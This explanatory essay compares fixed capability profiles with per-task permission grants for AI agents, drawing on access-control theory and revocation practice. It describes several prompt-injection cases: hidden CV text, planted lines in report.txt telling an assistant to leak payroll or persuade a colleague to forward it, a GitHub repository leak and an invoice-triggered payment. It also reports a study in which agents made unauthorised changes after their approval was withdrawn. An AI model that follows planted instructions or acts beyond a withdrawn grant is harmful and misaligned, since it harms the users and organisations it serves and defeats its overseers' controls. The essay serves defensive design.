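# Per-task capability grants versus fixed capability profiles for deployed AI

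## Limiting what a model can do and limiting what it may do

Developers limit deployed AI systems in two broad ways. They can settle during training what a model is able to do, which gives it a fixed capability profile that is the same for every user and task. Or they can give it tools, access to data, or even some of its internal abilities for one task and take them back when the task ends. These per-task grants come from least privilege, the old computer security rule that a program or user should hold only the permissions its current job needs.

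Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that can read the files on a shared drive, send mail and answer questions about biology. An employee asks it to summarise report.txt for one colleague. The job requires only reading one file and sending one message to one address, but the assistant can probably also open the payroll folder, email strangers and draw on whatever it knows about viruses. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes the usual company arrangement as a static set of credentials covering everything the role might ever need.

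### Three places to set a limit

The model inside the assistant is a neural network. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to set the strength of each connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which gives it a broad base of knowledge. Post-training refines the model, often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples. When somebody uses the model, it computes an answer using its weights. The product the employee sees is a larger system that adds a chat window, filters, tools and credentials to the model. If the system can pursue a goal by choosing and using tools itself, it is an agent.

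A supplier can build a limit into a model's weights, for example by leaving virology papers out of the training data (data filtering) or by training the finished model further to remove what it learned from them (unlearning). Both methods are meant to produce an assistant that has no knowledge of virology to give any user, on any task.

A supplier can also limit what a model can do on a single request. The supplier keeps the model's virology knowledge in a separable part of the network and leaves that part out when the request concerns report.txt. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built networks of this kind, with a removable module for each sensitive subject.

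The company can also leave the model unchanged and restrict its credentials and tools. For example, it can issue a credential that opens only report.txt, connect a mail tool that sends to only one address, and revoke both once the message is sent.

### Capability, permission and authority

Roland and colleagues define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. A capability profile is a collection of such abilities. Summarising a text is a capability of the assistant's model. Sending mail is only partly a capability, because the model can compose the message but delivering it requires something outside the model.

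A permission is a rule or credential that lets a system perform a given operation on a given resource. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) write a permission as a pair, such as "read" and "report.txt", and use "grant" to mean the policy decision that gives a system one or more permissions. In a per-task design, the grant also has a stated purpose and an end point, and it may cover an internal ability of the model as well as a file.

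An assistant's authority, meaning what it can bring about, can extend beyond its permissions, meaning what it may do directly. Miller and Shapiro explain the difference in *Paradigm Regained*, a paper on access control in operating systems, with an example of two users. Alice has permission to read a certain file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he has the authority to read the file without the permission, because he can get its contents through her. The assistant is often in Bob's position. Suppose it has permission to read report.txt and to email one colleague, who can open the payroll folder. If the assistant asks for the payroll figures and the colleague pastes them into a reply, it has obtained data that none of its own permissions cover. A check of its permissions alone would not reveal this.

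"Capability" has a second meaning in computer security, and the two are often confused. Miller and Shapiro use the word for an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use, which is unambiguously called a capability token. They illustrate the idea with the Unix command line. When a user types `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two file names. It must be able to open any file the user might have named, so it runs with all of the user's access to the file system. When a user types `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` to make the same copy, the command line opens both files first and passes them to the program, which could do its job with no other access. Similarly, an assistant that receives the name "report.txt" needs access to any file the user might have named, while one that receives the opened file could work without that access.

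Writers on AI agents use "capability" both for what a model can do and for what it may do. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) is about the tools an agent can see, which it treats as the agent's standing authority. Noyan uses "capability scoping" to mean withholding credentials. Roland and colleagues use "capability" to mean what the network can do. A reader who misses this difference may conclude that a developer can withhold knowledge from a model as reliably as a company can withhold a credential.

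In the model of computation that Miller and Shapiro describe, a program can get access to an object only from somebody who already has it. Plain data is different, because a program that can work out a number, even a private key, needs no permission to have it. An answer to a biology question is data in this sense. If a company refuses to open its payroll folder to an assistant, the assistant cannot reason its way in. But if a developer removes a biological fact from a model, the model may still be able to work it out from the facts that remain.

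### Capabilities and affordances

Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has supplied a vocabulary that keeps ability and access apart. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, use "available affordances" for the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system has, such as an internet connection. They then distinguish three sets of behaviour:

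- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now. A system that knows how to browse the web but has no connection is absolutely capable of browsing and contextually incapable of it.
- Reachable capabilities add whatever the system could do with affordances it can obtain from where it stands. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to a calculator.

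A fixed profile reduces a model's absolute capabilities. A grant of tools leaves those unchanged and reduces its contextual capabilities, but the grant is only as effective as its limits on reachable capabilities. If a helpful colleague passes the model the payroll figures, the grant has failed to limit what the model can reach.

Sharkey and colleagues also separate capabilities from propensities, a system's tendencies to do one thing rather than another. A model that declines a harmful request usually has the ability to fulfil it but tends not to. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers of the most advanced models to examine propensities and affordances as well as capabilities.

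Giving a model access to information can also give it new abilities. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a model with no skill at cyberattacks may show some once its instructions include the documentation for attack software, because models can learn from text they are given. So even if a supplier filters virology out of the training data, a model can regain some of that knowledge by reading a virology manual on the company's shared drive. A fixed capability profile therefore depends partly on file permissions.

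### The case for each design

A fixed profile is attractive because the supplier doesn't have to guard abilities the model lacks. If the assistant was never trained on virology, a thief who copies the weights doesn't get that ability, and a user can't talk the assistant into using it. Roland and colleagues describe separately trained models with different profiles as a "gold standard" for access control. Because such a model was never trained on the filtered data, it resists elicitation, which is the use of prompts, examples or fine-tuning to bring out abilities a model doesn't show by default. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, likewise rate careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a model after release.

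Removing an ability from a model removes it for every user. Knowledge that helps people make vaccines overlaps with knowledge that helps them make weapons, and a colleague in the company's laboratory may need it even if the person summarising report.txt does not. The supplier could train a second model for the laboratory, but each additional profile requires another full training run, which Roland and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

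Per-task grants keep a capability available for the tasks that need it. Parkinson and colleagues give a case close to the running example. A coding assistant connects to GitHub, a service where programmers store their projects, with a broad credential that lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every project its user can reach. To summarise the open issues of one project, it needs two tools that only read. An attacker has reportedly exploited this kind of surplus by placing an instruction in a public project that led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them. A credential limited to reading the one project would have stopped the attack. But the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires writing, and the one after that may involve another project, so no single fixed setting suits all three.

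Noyan argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential that is absent from its context, however good it is at reasoning or evasion. This is close to true by definition, though the agent might reach the same result by another route. The difficulty is then deciding which permissions the task needs. In Noyan's design, a classifier predicts them from a description of the task, and Noyan concedes that an attacker who can alter the description can get the classifier to grant too much. The argument extends to abilities inside the model only if switching an ability off leaves it as thoroughly absent as a credential that was never issued, and that has to be established by experiment.

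Several designs fall between the two. Roland and colleagues survey most of them. Parkinson and colleagues propose the last one but have not yet tested how well it works.

| Design | What the developer or owner does | What remains while the ability or access is off |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline certain requests | The whole ability, behind a tendency to decline |
| Input and output filters | Runs separate classifiers over requests and replies | The whole ability |
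| Unlearning | Trains the finished model further to remove an ability | Often enough for brief fine-tuning to restore it |
| Model branching | Trains a base model on filtered data, then fine-tunes one copy per sensitive subject | In the base model, only what the filtered data taught; each copy needs its own deployment |
| Adapters | Keeps each subject in a small add-on to a shared base model | The same, though the add-on may be too small to learn the subject well |
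| Switchable modules | Trains removable parts inside one model and runs only the permitted ones | The ability stays in the stored weights but out of the computation |
| Leased permissions | Gives an agent a small baseline and lends it more for a limited time | All of the model's abilities, with only baseline access |

### Capability control as a separate goal from alignment

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* against relying on alignment training alone. In their account, alignment makes a model follow human intentions and values, but what those require depends on context. For example, a chemistry explanation that suits a classroom may be illegal elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore want some limits to hold in every context, so that a model never gives anyone detailed guidance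 on making a human pathogen more lethal, for instance. They call imposing such limits capability control.

Siddiqui and colleagues sort the methods into three layers. Controlling the training data requires developers to find nearly every document that teaches the unwanted ability. Control through learning, such as refusal training or unlearning, often suppresses an ability without removing it, and further training can bring it back. Controls on the surrounding system can sometimes give firm guarantees about tool use, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can bypass them. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend using all three layers because each fails differently.

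They answer two objections. The first is that a perfectly aligned model would need no further control. They reply that hard limits serve as a backstop for when alignment fails. The second is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove without damaging the rest. They accept the difficulty, but reply that making an ability take substantial resources to recover still stops most realistic attackers, who have limited resources. This second reply is sound, but a limit that can be overcome with enough resources is weaker than the absolute prohibition they set out to defend.

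The argument also weighs against per-task grants more than it may seem to. A grant depends on context by design, so the laboratory gets the virology and the person with report.txt does not. Even if the company enforces its decision strictly, it may have based that decision on a false story. This favours a fixed limit for abilities that nobody legitimately needs. But a fixed limit on virology in general, which Roland and colleagues want to keep available to trusted users, would also lock out the people making vaccines.

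### Four adversaries

The value of these limits depends on who is trying to get past them and what access that person has. Someone with query access can only send requests to a model and read the replies, while someone with weight access holds the model's parameters and can run and retrain it at will. Developers give everyone weight access when they publish a model for download, and a thief who steals the weights gains the same access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall a model published for download and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

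A customer who misuses a model has an account and can query it, and wants harmful output, such as help with a pathogen. Limiting the model's access to files and mail hardly helps, because the harm is in the text of the answer. Using a model that lacks the relevant knowledge is a good defence. Keeping the ability switched off for that customer also works well, as long as the customer cannot get it switched on by posing as a virologist.

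An attacker without an account can still give an AI system instructions by hiding them in content the system will read. This is called prompt injection, and the system may follow the instructions as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. Current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data, because they only predict the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this and advises developers to limit what the system can do by means that do not depend on the model.

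In the running example, the attacker uses text in report.txt to tell the assistant to mail the payroll folder to an outside address. Removing the model's knowledge of virology would not prevent this, because the theft uses the same abilities as the legitimate job, reading and mailing. The supplier cannot train those abilities away without leaving the assistant unable to do that job. Task-limited permissions stop the theft, though the planted text could still corrupt the summary that the colleague receives.

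A misaligned agent pursues aims its developer did not intend, even without an outsider's involvement. Noyan's threat model includes this case, and Parkinson and colleagues treat the model and everything in its context as potentially hostile, so both keep the power to issue credentials outside the agent. Such an agent might still ask for more than the task requires or work through people and programs that have wider access. A fixed profile helps only if it leaves out an ability the agent would need, such as skill at breaking into other computers.

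The company's credentials, filters and expiry dates don't constrain someone who holds the weights. If the stolen or published file includes a switchable virology module, the holder can switch it on. The main remaining protection is what the developer left out of training, though Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with enough data and computing power to recover part of a missing ability by fine-tuning.

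## What access-control theory says about granting authority for one task

Access control is the part of computer security that governs which users and programs may use which files, devices and services. Much of its theory dates from the 1960s and 1970s, when many people began sharing one computer. It applies to an AI agent's tools and credentials but not to what a model knows, so this section compares per-task grants with a standing set of permissions rather than a fixed capability profile.

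Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight principles for designing secure systems. One is least privilege, which means using "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage an accident or error can do and leaves investigators fewer programs to check if somebody misuses a privilege. Two other principles help enforce it. A system should refuse access unless a rule permits it (fail-safe defaults), and it should check every access to every object (complete mediation).

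Saltzer and Schroeder didn't define how long a "job" lasts, so it could mean an employee's whole position or the few minutes it takes to summarise report.txt. One of their examples supports the shorter reading. A user responsible for valuable information might take on a second identity, without access to that information, for unrelated work. But they warned that letting programs change permissions while the system runs adds a lot of complexity, and they offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

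### The access matrix, access lists and capability tokens

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described permissions as a table, the access matrix. Each column is an object, such as a file. Each row is a domain, meaning a context in which a program has a particular set of powers. The cells list the operations that each domain may perform on each object. Part of the matrix for the running example might look like this:

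| Domain | report.txt | Payroll folder | Colleague's mailbox | Outside mailboxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with standing permissions | read | read | send | send |
| Assistant with a grant for this task | read | – | send | – |
| Colleague | – | read | – | send |

With standing permissions, the assistant has one row for all its work. With per-task grants, it gets a new row for each task.

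Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems store it in pieces. One way is to keep each column with its object, as an access list of who may use it. Another is to give each program its own row, as a collection of capability tokens. Dennis and Van Horn (1966) proposed the token design in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. Saltzer and Schroeder compare an access list to a shop clerk's list of credit customers, and a token to a door key. They also explain how a computer could stop programs from forging tokens. Every memory location has an extra bit marking whether it holds a token, and ordinary write instructions always turn that bit off. So a program can write the same numbers a token contains, but the computer won't accept them as a token.

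The two designs can record the same matrix, but *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that they are not equivalent in use. In an access-list system, a program asks for a file by name, and the system checks whether anything permits the program to open it. The program never chooses which of its permissions to use, an arrangement the paper calls ambient authority. In a token system, the program has to choose which token to present.

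Access lists also have to name the users or programs they admit. The lists are hard to keep up to date when users and programs come and go constantly, so in practice they name user accounts rather than individual runs of a program. If an assistant handled hundreds of tasks a day and each task counted as a separate user, somebody would have to edit the list on every file involved in each task. A system that uses tokens instead gives each run the ones it needs when it starts.

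Tokens have disadvantages too. In the basic design that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, a holder can copy a token and give it away, and the owner of a file can't easily find out who has access or revoke it. They observe that most real systems combine tokens with access lists. A guard checks a person against a list, then issues temporary tickets that the lower levels of the system accept. A per-task grant could work the same way. The company's system would check that the employee may read report.txt, then issue the assistant a temporary token for that file alone.

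### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler is a program that translates code into a form a computer can run.

1. The compiler kept statistics in a file called STAT. So that it could write to this file, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory.
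2. The same directory contained BILL, the company's billing records.
3. Users could name a file to receive debugging output from the compiler. One user gave the name BILL.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The user had no right to change BILL, and the compiler had that right only for its own housekeeping. Hardy calls the compiler a deputy serving two masters, with no way to keep their authority separate. The obvious repairs don't work well. If the compiler rejected the name BILL, the directory would still contain other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. If it rejected the whole directory, it would block users who had legitimate access to it. The system's developers added a command that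 let a program state which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy's solution is to give the compiler a token for STAT and have each user supply a token for the debugging file. A user with no token for BILL can't supply one, and the compiler has no other way to write to BILL.

An assistant with standing permissions is in the same position as the compiler. It has access to the payroll folder because some other task may need it. If a line planted in report.txt tells the assistant to mail that folder to an outsider, the assistant can do so with its own valid credentials.

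*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes a longer version. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that its own job was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it can't detect that the request began in a stranger's email.

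Tokens solve the payroll case because naming a folder doesn't grant access to it. If the assistant holds only a token for report.txt and another for mailing one colleague, it can't open the payroll folder even if it tries to follow the planted line.

But suppose the task is to check report.txt against the payroll folder and send the colleague the department's total. The assistant now needs a token for payroll, and the planted line can be an instruction to include every individual salary. Hardy's compiler is safe from this because its programmers fixed in advance what it does with each token. A language model's use of a token depends on the text it reads, which includes both the user's request and the planted line.

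Miller and colleagues claim only that tokens prevent the common case of the confused deputy, in which an attacker names something the attacker may not use. They add that a deputy must also remember what each token is for. An assistant that an attacker can persuade to abandon its purpose doesn't meet that condition, so Surapani and colleagues go too far when they write that a confused deputy "cannot arise" in a system that strictly follows the token discipline.

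### Passing on less authority

Agents often hand part of a task to other agents. Under the rule of attenuated delegation, an agent may pass on less authority than it has, but never more.

Lampson's access matrix contains an early way to limit the copying of rights. A right can carry a copy flag, and a domain can copy the right to another domain only if the flag is on. If it leaves the flag off the copy, the recipient can use the right but not pass it on. But an object's owner can give any domain any right to that object, so a task grant should not include ownership.

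Surapani and colleagues describe a more flexible version using macaroons, which are credentials that a holder can restrict before passing them on. If the assistant gets a second agent to read report.txt, it can add conditions such as "one use" and "the next five minutes" to its own credential and pass on the restricted version. This works only if the service that checks the credential can interpret the conditions. In the invoice case, a read-only condition on the credential would have stopped the payment.

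### The undecidability result

If programs can pass permissions on, anyone granting one will want to know where it could end up. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a computer could always work this out. Their model is an access matrix with a fixed set of commands for changing it. A command can require certain rights to be present in certain cells before it adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys rows and columns. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, from a given starting matrix, could put a particular right in a cell that didn't have it before.

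Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. The commands can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each row of the matrix stands for one cell of the tape, and the rights in it record the symbol there and the state of the machine. One particular right appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that answered the safety question for every system could therefore predict whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, which mathematicians already knew was impossible.

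Despite this result, people can still prove particular systems safe. Harrison and colleagues say so themselves, and they give an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they admit that such systems are "not terribly realistic". (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof about how hard that case is.) If a system has no commands that create new rows or columns, an algorithm can always determine whether it is safe, but may take impractically long. By contrast, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in 1976 for which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread the theorem as ruling out such analysis altogether.

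Designers of per-task grants can choose rules that make it easy to determine what an assistant could be permitted to do. If the assistant can't pass permissions on or acquire new ones, its row in the access matrix never grows, and anyone can read its permissions there. If it can delegate, but only by attenuation (passing on no more authority than it has), no agent further down the chain can hold a permission outside the original grant. The analysis becomes hard again when agents can create other agents and exchange permissions under complex conditions.

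### A grant for report.txt

A grant can be written as a list of entries with six fields: tool, operation, object, recipient, number of calls and expiry. The summary task needs two entries:

- `(files, read, report.txt, none, 1, 10:30)`
- `(mail, send, message, colleague, 1, 10:30)`

This is much narrower than what most services offer. OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens, expresses permissions as scopes such as files.read. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope like this doesn't specify which documents the task concerns, who may receive the results or when the task ends.

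Suppose report.txt contains planted instructions and the assistant follows them. It tries to read the payroll folder, and the system refuses because the object doesn't match. It then tries to mail the report to an outside address, and the system refuses because the recipient doesn't match.

Finally, it sends its one permitted message to the colleague: "Finance needs the March payroll file. Please forward it to the address below before noon." Every field matches, so the system delivers the message. The colleague, who can open the payroll folder and write to outside addresses, trusts the message because it came from the company's own assistant, and forwards the file.

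The attack exploits the difference between permission and authority. Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority, and they consider the difference enormous. Permissions alone give only a conservative limit on authority. The assistant can't reach the payroll folder if no chain of permitted contacts leads there, but if a chain exists, it might, depending on how everyone along the chain behaves. Harrison and colleagues suggest leaving trusted users out of the access matrix when testing for safety, which here would remove the person the attack depends on.

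Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which least privilege should apply to an agent, and the six fields cover only some of them:

- **Tool list:** which tools the agent can see. The grant shows it files and mail, and no others.
- **Invocation:** whether the current step needs the tool. The limit of one call is a crude substitute for checking this.
- **Argument:** the details of a call, such as the file, the recipient or the content. The grant fixes the file and the recipient but leaves the text of the message open.
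- **Data:** how much of a tool's output reaches the model. The file service could remove phone numbers from report.txt before returning it, but the grant has no field for this.
- **Delegation:** what the agent may hand to another agent. The grant has no field for this either.

To stop the payroll message, the company would need an argument-level rule about what the text may say. Some of these rules are easy, such as a ban on outside addresses in the message. A general rule that the message must be an honest summary is harder because it requires judging meaning, and if another language model does the judging, an attacker can try to mislead that model too.

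Combining permitted information causes a related problem. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a personal assistant with access to a calendar, locations, emails and contacts may infer a relationship that none of those sources discloses. Checking each call separately would not detect this.

### The argument for task-level grants

The case for granting permissions by task rather than by role rests on four premises:

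1. Least privilege should apply to AI agents.
2. Organisations assign permissions by role because nobody could set up new ones for everything an employee does in a day.
3. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and work out the permissions before the agent starts.
4. Software can issue and withdraw permissions at little cost.

If all four hold, the reason for settling for roles doesn't apply to agents, and they should get their permissions task by task.

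The claim about roles is plausible, and Miller and colleagues' account of access lists supports it. Administrators list people rather than running programs because there are fewer people and they change less often. The resulting permissions are often a poor fit. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a "support assistant" role, which covers permissions that ought to vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data.

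The premise about text is the weakest. An instruction such as "triage these tickets" states a goal but not the operations it involves, so software has to infer whether triage includes closing duplicates or writing to customers. The text may also come partly from an attacker. Noyan concedes this about the classifier described earlier. Surapani and colleagues raise the same concern about PAuth, which derives narrow permissions from a task's wording, because a manipulated prompt may call for more than the user intended.

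One defence is to decide the grant from the employee's own words before the assistant opens any file. This keeps instructions planted in report.txt from influencing the grant, but it doesn't help if the employee has pasted in text from elsewhere. It also fails when a task grows. Suppose report.txt refers to appendix.xlsx for the main figures, and the assistant asks for permission to open it. The reference may be genuine or written by an attacker, and the assistant has already read report.txt when it makes the request. The system could ask the employee, but Surapani and colleagues warn that people asked too many such questions start approving them mechanically.

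Despite this objection, per-task grants are at least as safe as roles if the company also caps every grant at what the role would have allowed. A poisoned description can then lead to no more access than the assistant would always have had under a standing role. The more serious problem is that a grant that is too narrow stops legitimate work. If that happens often, employees may start asking for broad grants to avoid interruptions, and those grants would work much like roles.

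Access-control theory can't supply the list of permissions a task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder refer to the privileges "necessary to complete the job" without giving a procedure for finding them. Lampson's matrix records decisions already made, and Harrison and colleagues start from a matrix already filled in. Surapani and colleagues report that nobody has settled how to describe a task so that a machine can enforce the description and a user can understand it. Whether the assistant needs appendix.xlsx depends on what report.txt contains and what the colleague wants to know, so experiments are needed to find out how well software can predict such needs.

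## How a grant is withdrawn and what withdrawal cannot undo

The grant for report.txt in the last section expired at 10:30. An expiry time is enough when a task runs to schedule, but the company may need to end the grant sooner, for example if somebody steals the credential or the employee cancels the job. By then the assistant may have passed the grant on, started an action or saved what it read.

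### Four ways to end a grant

A grant with an expiry time is a kind of lease, which ends unless the issuer renews it. Many systems use a self-contained token, which carries an expiry time and the issuer's signature. A file service can check both without contacting the issuer, so checks are fast and work even when the issuer is offline. But this also means the issuer can't cancel an individual token early, so the token keeps working until it expires. A shorter lifetime reduces that delay but requires more renewals.

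Redell's 1974 thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, described a way to revoke access early. The company gives the assistant a token for a small forwarding program instead of one for report.txt. The forwarder passes requests on to the file, and the company keeps a switch that disconnects it. Miller and colleagues use this design to refute the belief that nobody can revoke a capability token. Programmers call the forwarder a caretaker, and according to C2 Wiki's *Caretaker Pattern* it can also block some operations while allowing others. On a single computer, revocation takes effect at the next request. Every use takes an extra step, and the company has to install the forwarder before it hands over access. The method fails if the assistant gets a route around the forwarder. For example, if the file service replies with a standalone download link, that link still works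 after the company disconnects the forwarder.

Another method is for the service to check a central list each time it receives a token. The company revokes a token by changing its entry. If the list goes offline, the service must either refuse legitimate work or accept tokens without checking them. Services often keep local copies of the list to avoid the delay of a lookup on every call, but a revoked token keeps working wherever the copy is out of date.

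The bluntest way to withdraw a grant is to replace the key. This shuts out everyone who holds the old key, including anyone who stole it, but every legitimate program then needs the new one. Operators sometimes leave the old key working during the changeover, which gives a thief more time to use it. Microsoft warns in its guidance on agent permissions that sharing secrets among several agents makes revocation slow and incomplete.

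### How long a stolen token keeps working

Suppose an issuer creates a token at 10:00 and a thief copies it at 10:05. The table compares three designs using made-up but plausible numbers. The centrally checked token also lasts 30 days, and revoking it takes five seconds. The agent runs all day and makes six calls a minute.

| | Self-contained, 15 minutes | Self-contained, 30 days | 30 days, checked at every call |
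|---|---|---|---|
| Thief's remaining time if the company notices at 10:07 | 8 minutes | 29 days 23 h 53 min | 5 seconds |
| Thief's remaining time if the company notices at 12:05 | None | 29 days 21 h 55 min | 5 seconds |
| Thief's total time in the second case | 10 minutes | 29 days 23 h 55 min | 2 hours 5 seconds |
| Work for the issuer over 30 days | 2,880 tokens | 1 token | 1 token and 259,200 checks |

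After the company notices, a self-contained token with lifetime L stays usable for L minus its current age, or for no time if it has already expired. A centrally checked token stays usable for the revocation delay, d. If a system uses both methods, the token stays usable for the shorter of the two times.

Central checks help only after somebody notices the theft. If that takes two hours, the 15-minute token limits the damage more, even though nobody can revoke it. At a fifth of a second each, 2,880 renewals take less than ten minutes a month, but each one is another chance for an outage to interrupt the agent.

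These figures are for a thief who has only the access token. Many systems also issue a longer-lived refresh token, which is used to get new access tokens, and a thief who has it can keep getting them. One defence is rotation, in which the issuer replaces the refresh token each time the client uses it.

Revocation can also take much longer than five seconds. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, deleted a key in each of ten trials and kept sending requests with it. The keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16, so a deleted key could outlast a 15-minute token that nobody had revoked. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Google's service-account keys stopped working in about five seconds, which suggests that the longer delay is avoidable. Google first declined to fix the delay, then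 reopened the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug.

Even a short delay in revocation can matter. Leon cites earlier work on Amazon's cloud service, where deleted keys worked for another four seconds, long enough for a thief to create new credentials. Revoking the original key does not revoke those.

### What standards and suppliers recommend

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, and its authorization rules build on OAuth. In the July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires clients to send a token with every web request and servers to reject expired ones. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens, without specifying a lifetime, and requires refresh-token rotation for public clients, which are applications that can't keep their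 own credentials secret.

MCP makes authorization optional, and servers that communicate with the client through a local program's input and output take credentials from their environment instead. When those credentials expire depends on whoever put them there.

One MCP rule works against per-task grants. When a server refuses a request for lack of permission, the client can ask for a broader token. Under the July 2026 revision, the client then requests all the scopes it asked for before as well as the new ones. The previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), recommended that servers include existing scopes in such requests. Keeping the earlier scopes saves the user from repeated approvals, but an assistant that handles several tasks in one session can end up with permissions for all of them.

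OAuth also provides a way to cancel a token early. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that cancelling invalidates one named token at the server that issued it. A service that checks self-contained tokens on its own may not receive notice of the cancellation.

Microsoft advises companies to give each agent a stable identity and put time limits on its entitlements, meaning its roles, tokens and approvals. The identity lets the company manage the agent over its lifetime and trace what it did. For a task that needs more access, Microsoft recommends just-in-time elevation, in which the agent starts with a small set of permissions, gets extra ones for a single workflow and loses them automatically when it ends. Microsoft also tells companies to rehearse revocation, since temporary access without an expiry mechanism tends to become permanent.

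AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* similarly recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes and a fixed limit on what any grant can include. It warns against adding permissions whenever an agent hits an error and never removing them. Just-in-time elevation also depends on fast revocation. Leon notes that a supplier who creates a Google API key for a single task must wait 23 minutes after deleting the key before treating it as unusable.

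### Grants that a sub-agent holds

Suppose the assistant gives a second agent access to report.txt before the company withdraws the assistant's grant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which somebody shuts down a supervisor agent but its sub-agents keep running unseen. The paper recommends passing the shutdown signal down the chain and checking authority again at every privileged action.

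Confirming that everything has stopped is difficult. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a task puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then receives confirmation of cancellation, revokes the first token and sees the local program exit, but a remote worker can still pick up the queued message and complete the reservation. The signals show only that one service accepted a cancellation request, one token no longer works and one program has stopped.

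Revoking everything downstream causes a different problem, because another task may have its own valid grant to the same sub-agent. *VERA* (2026) proposes a rule for this. Let G be the network of delegations and e the link that the company withdraws. The agents to revoke are

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

meaning those with a chain of authority before the company removes the link and none afterwards. A shared agent keeps its access if another chain supports it. Zhu and Wang add that such an agent must explicitly switch to the surviving grant, or it could go on using authority from the withdrawn one.

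Zhu and Wang's protocol reports a shutdown as complete, incomplete or indeterminate. It gave the expected result in all 17 of their test cases, but none of those used real outside providers. If a provider supplies no evidence about its unfinished work, the result is always indeterminate.

### Actions already under way

An agent may check its approval, prepare an action and carry it out after somebody has withdrawn the approval. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested this with five models on tasks that changed records in local services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed a condition. Depending on the run, the agent got no signal, a notice of the change, or a tool for checking the current status. The table counts the runs in which the agent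 completed the task with an unauthorised change.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. The three strongest models almost always respected a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status tool consistently. In most of Qwen's failures involving a notice, it had sent the change along with the preparation step, before the notice could arrive.

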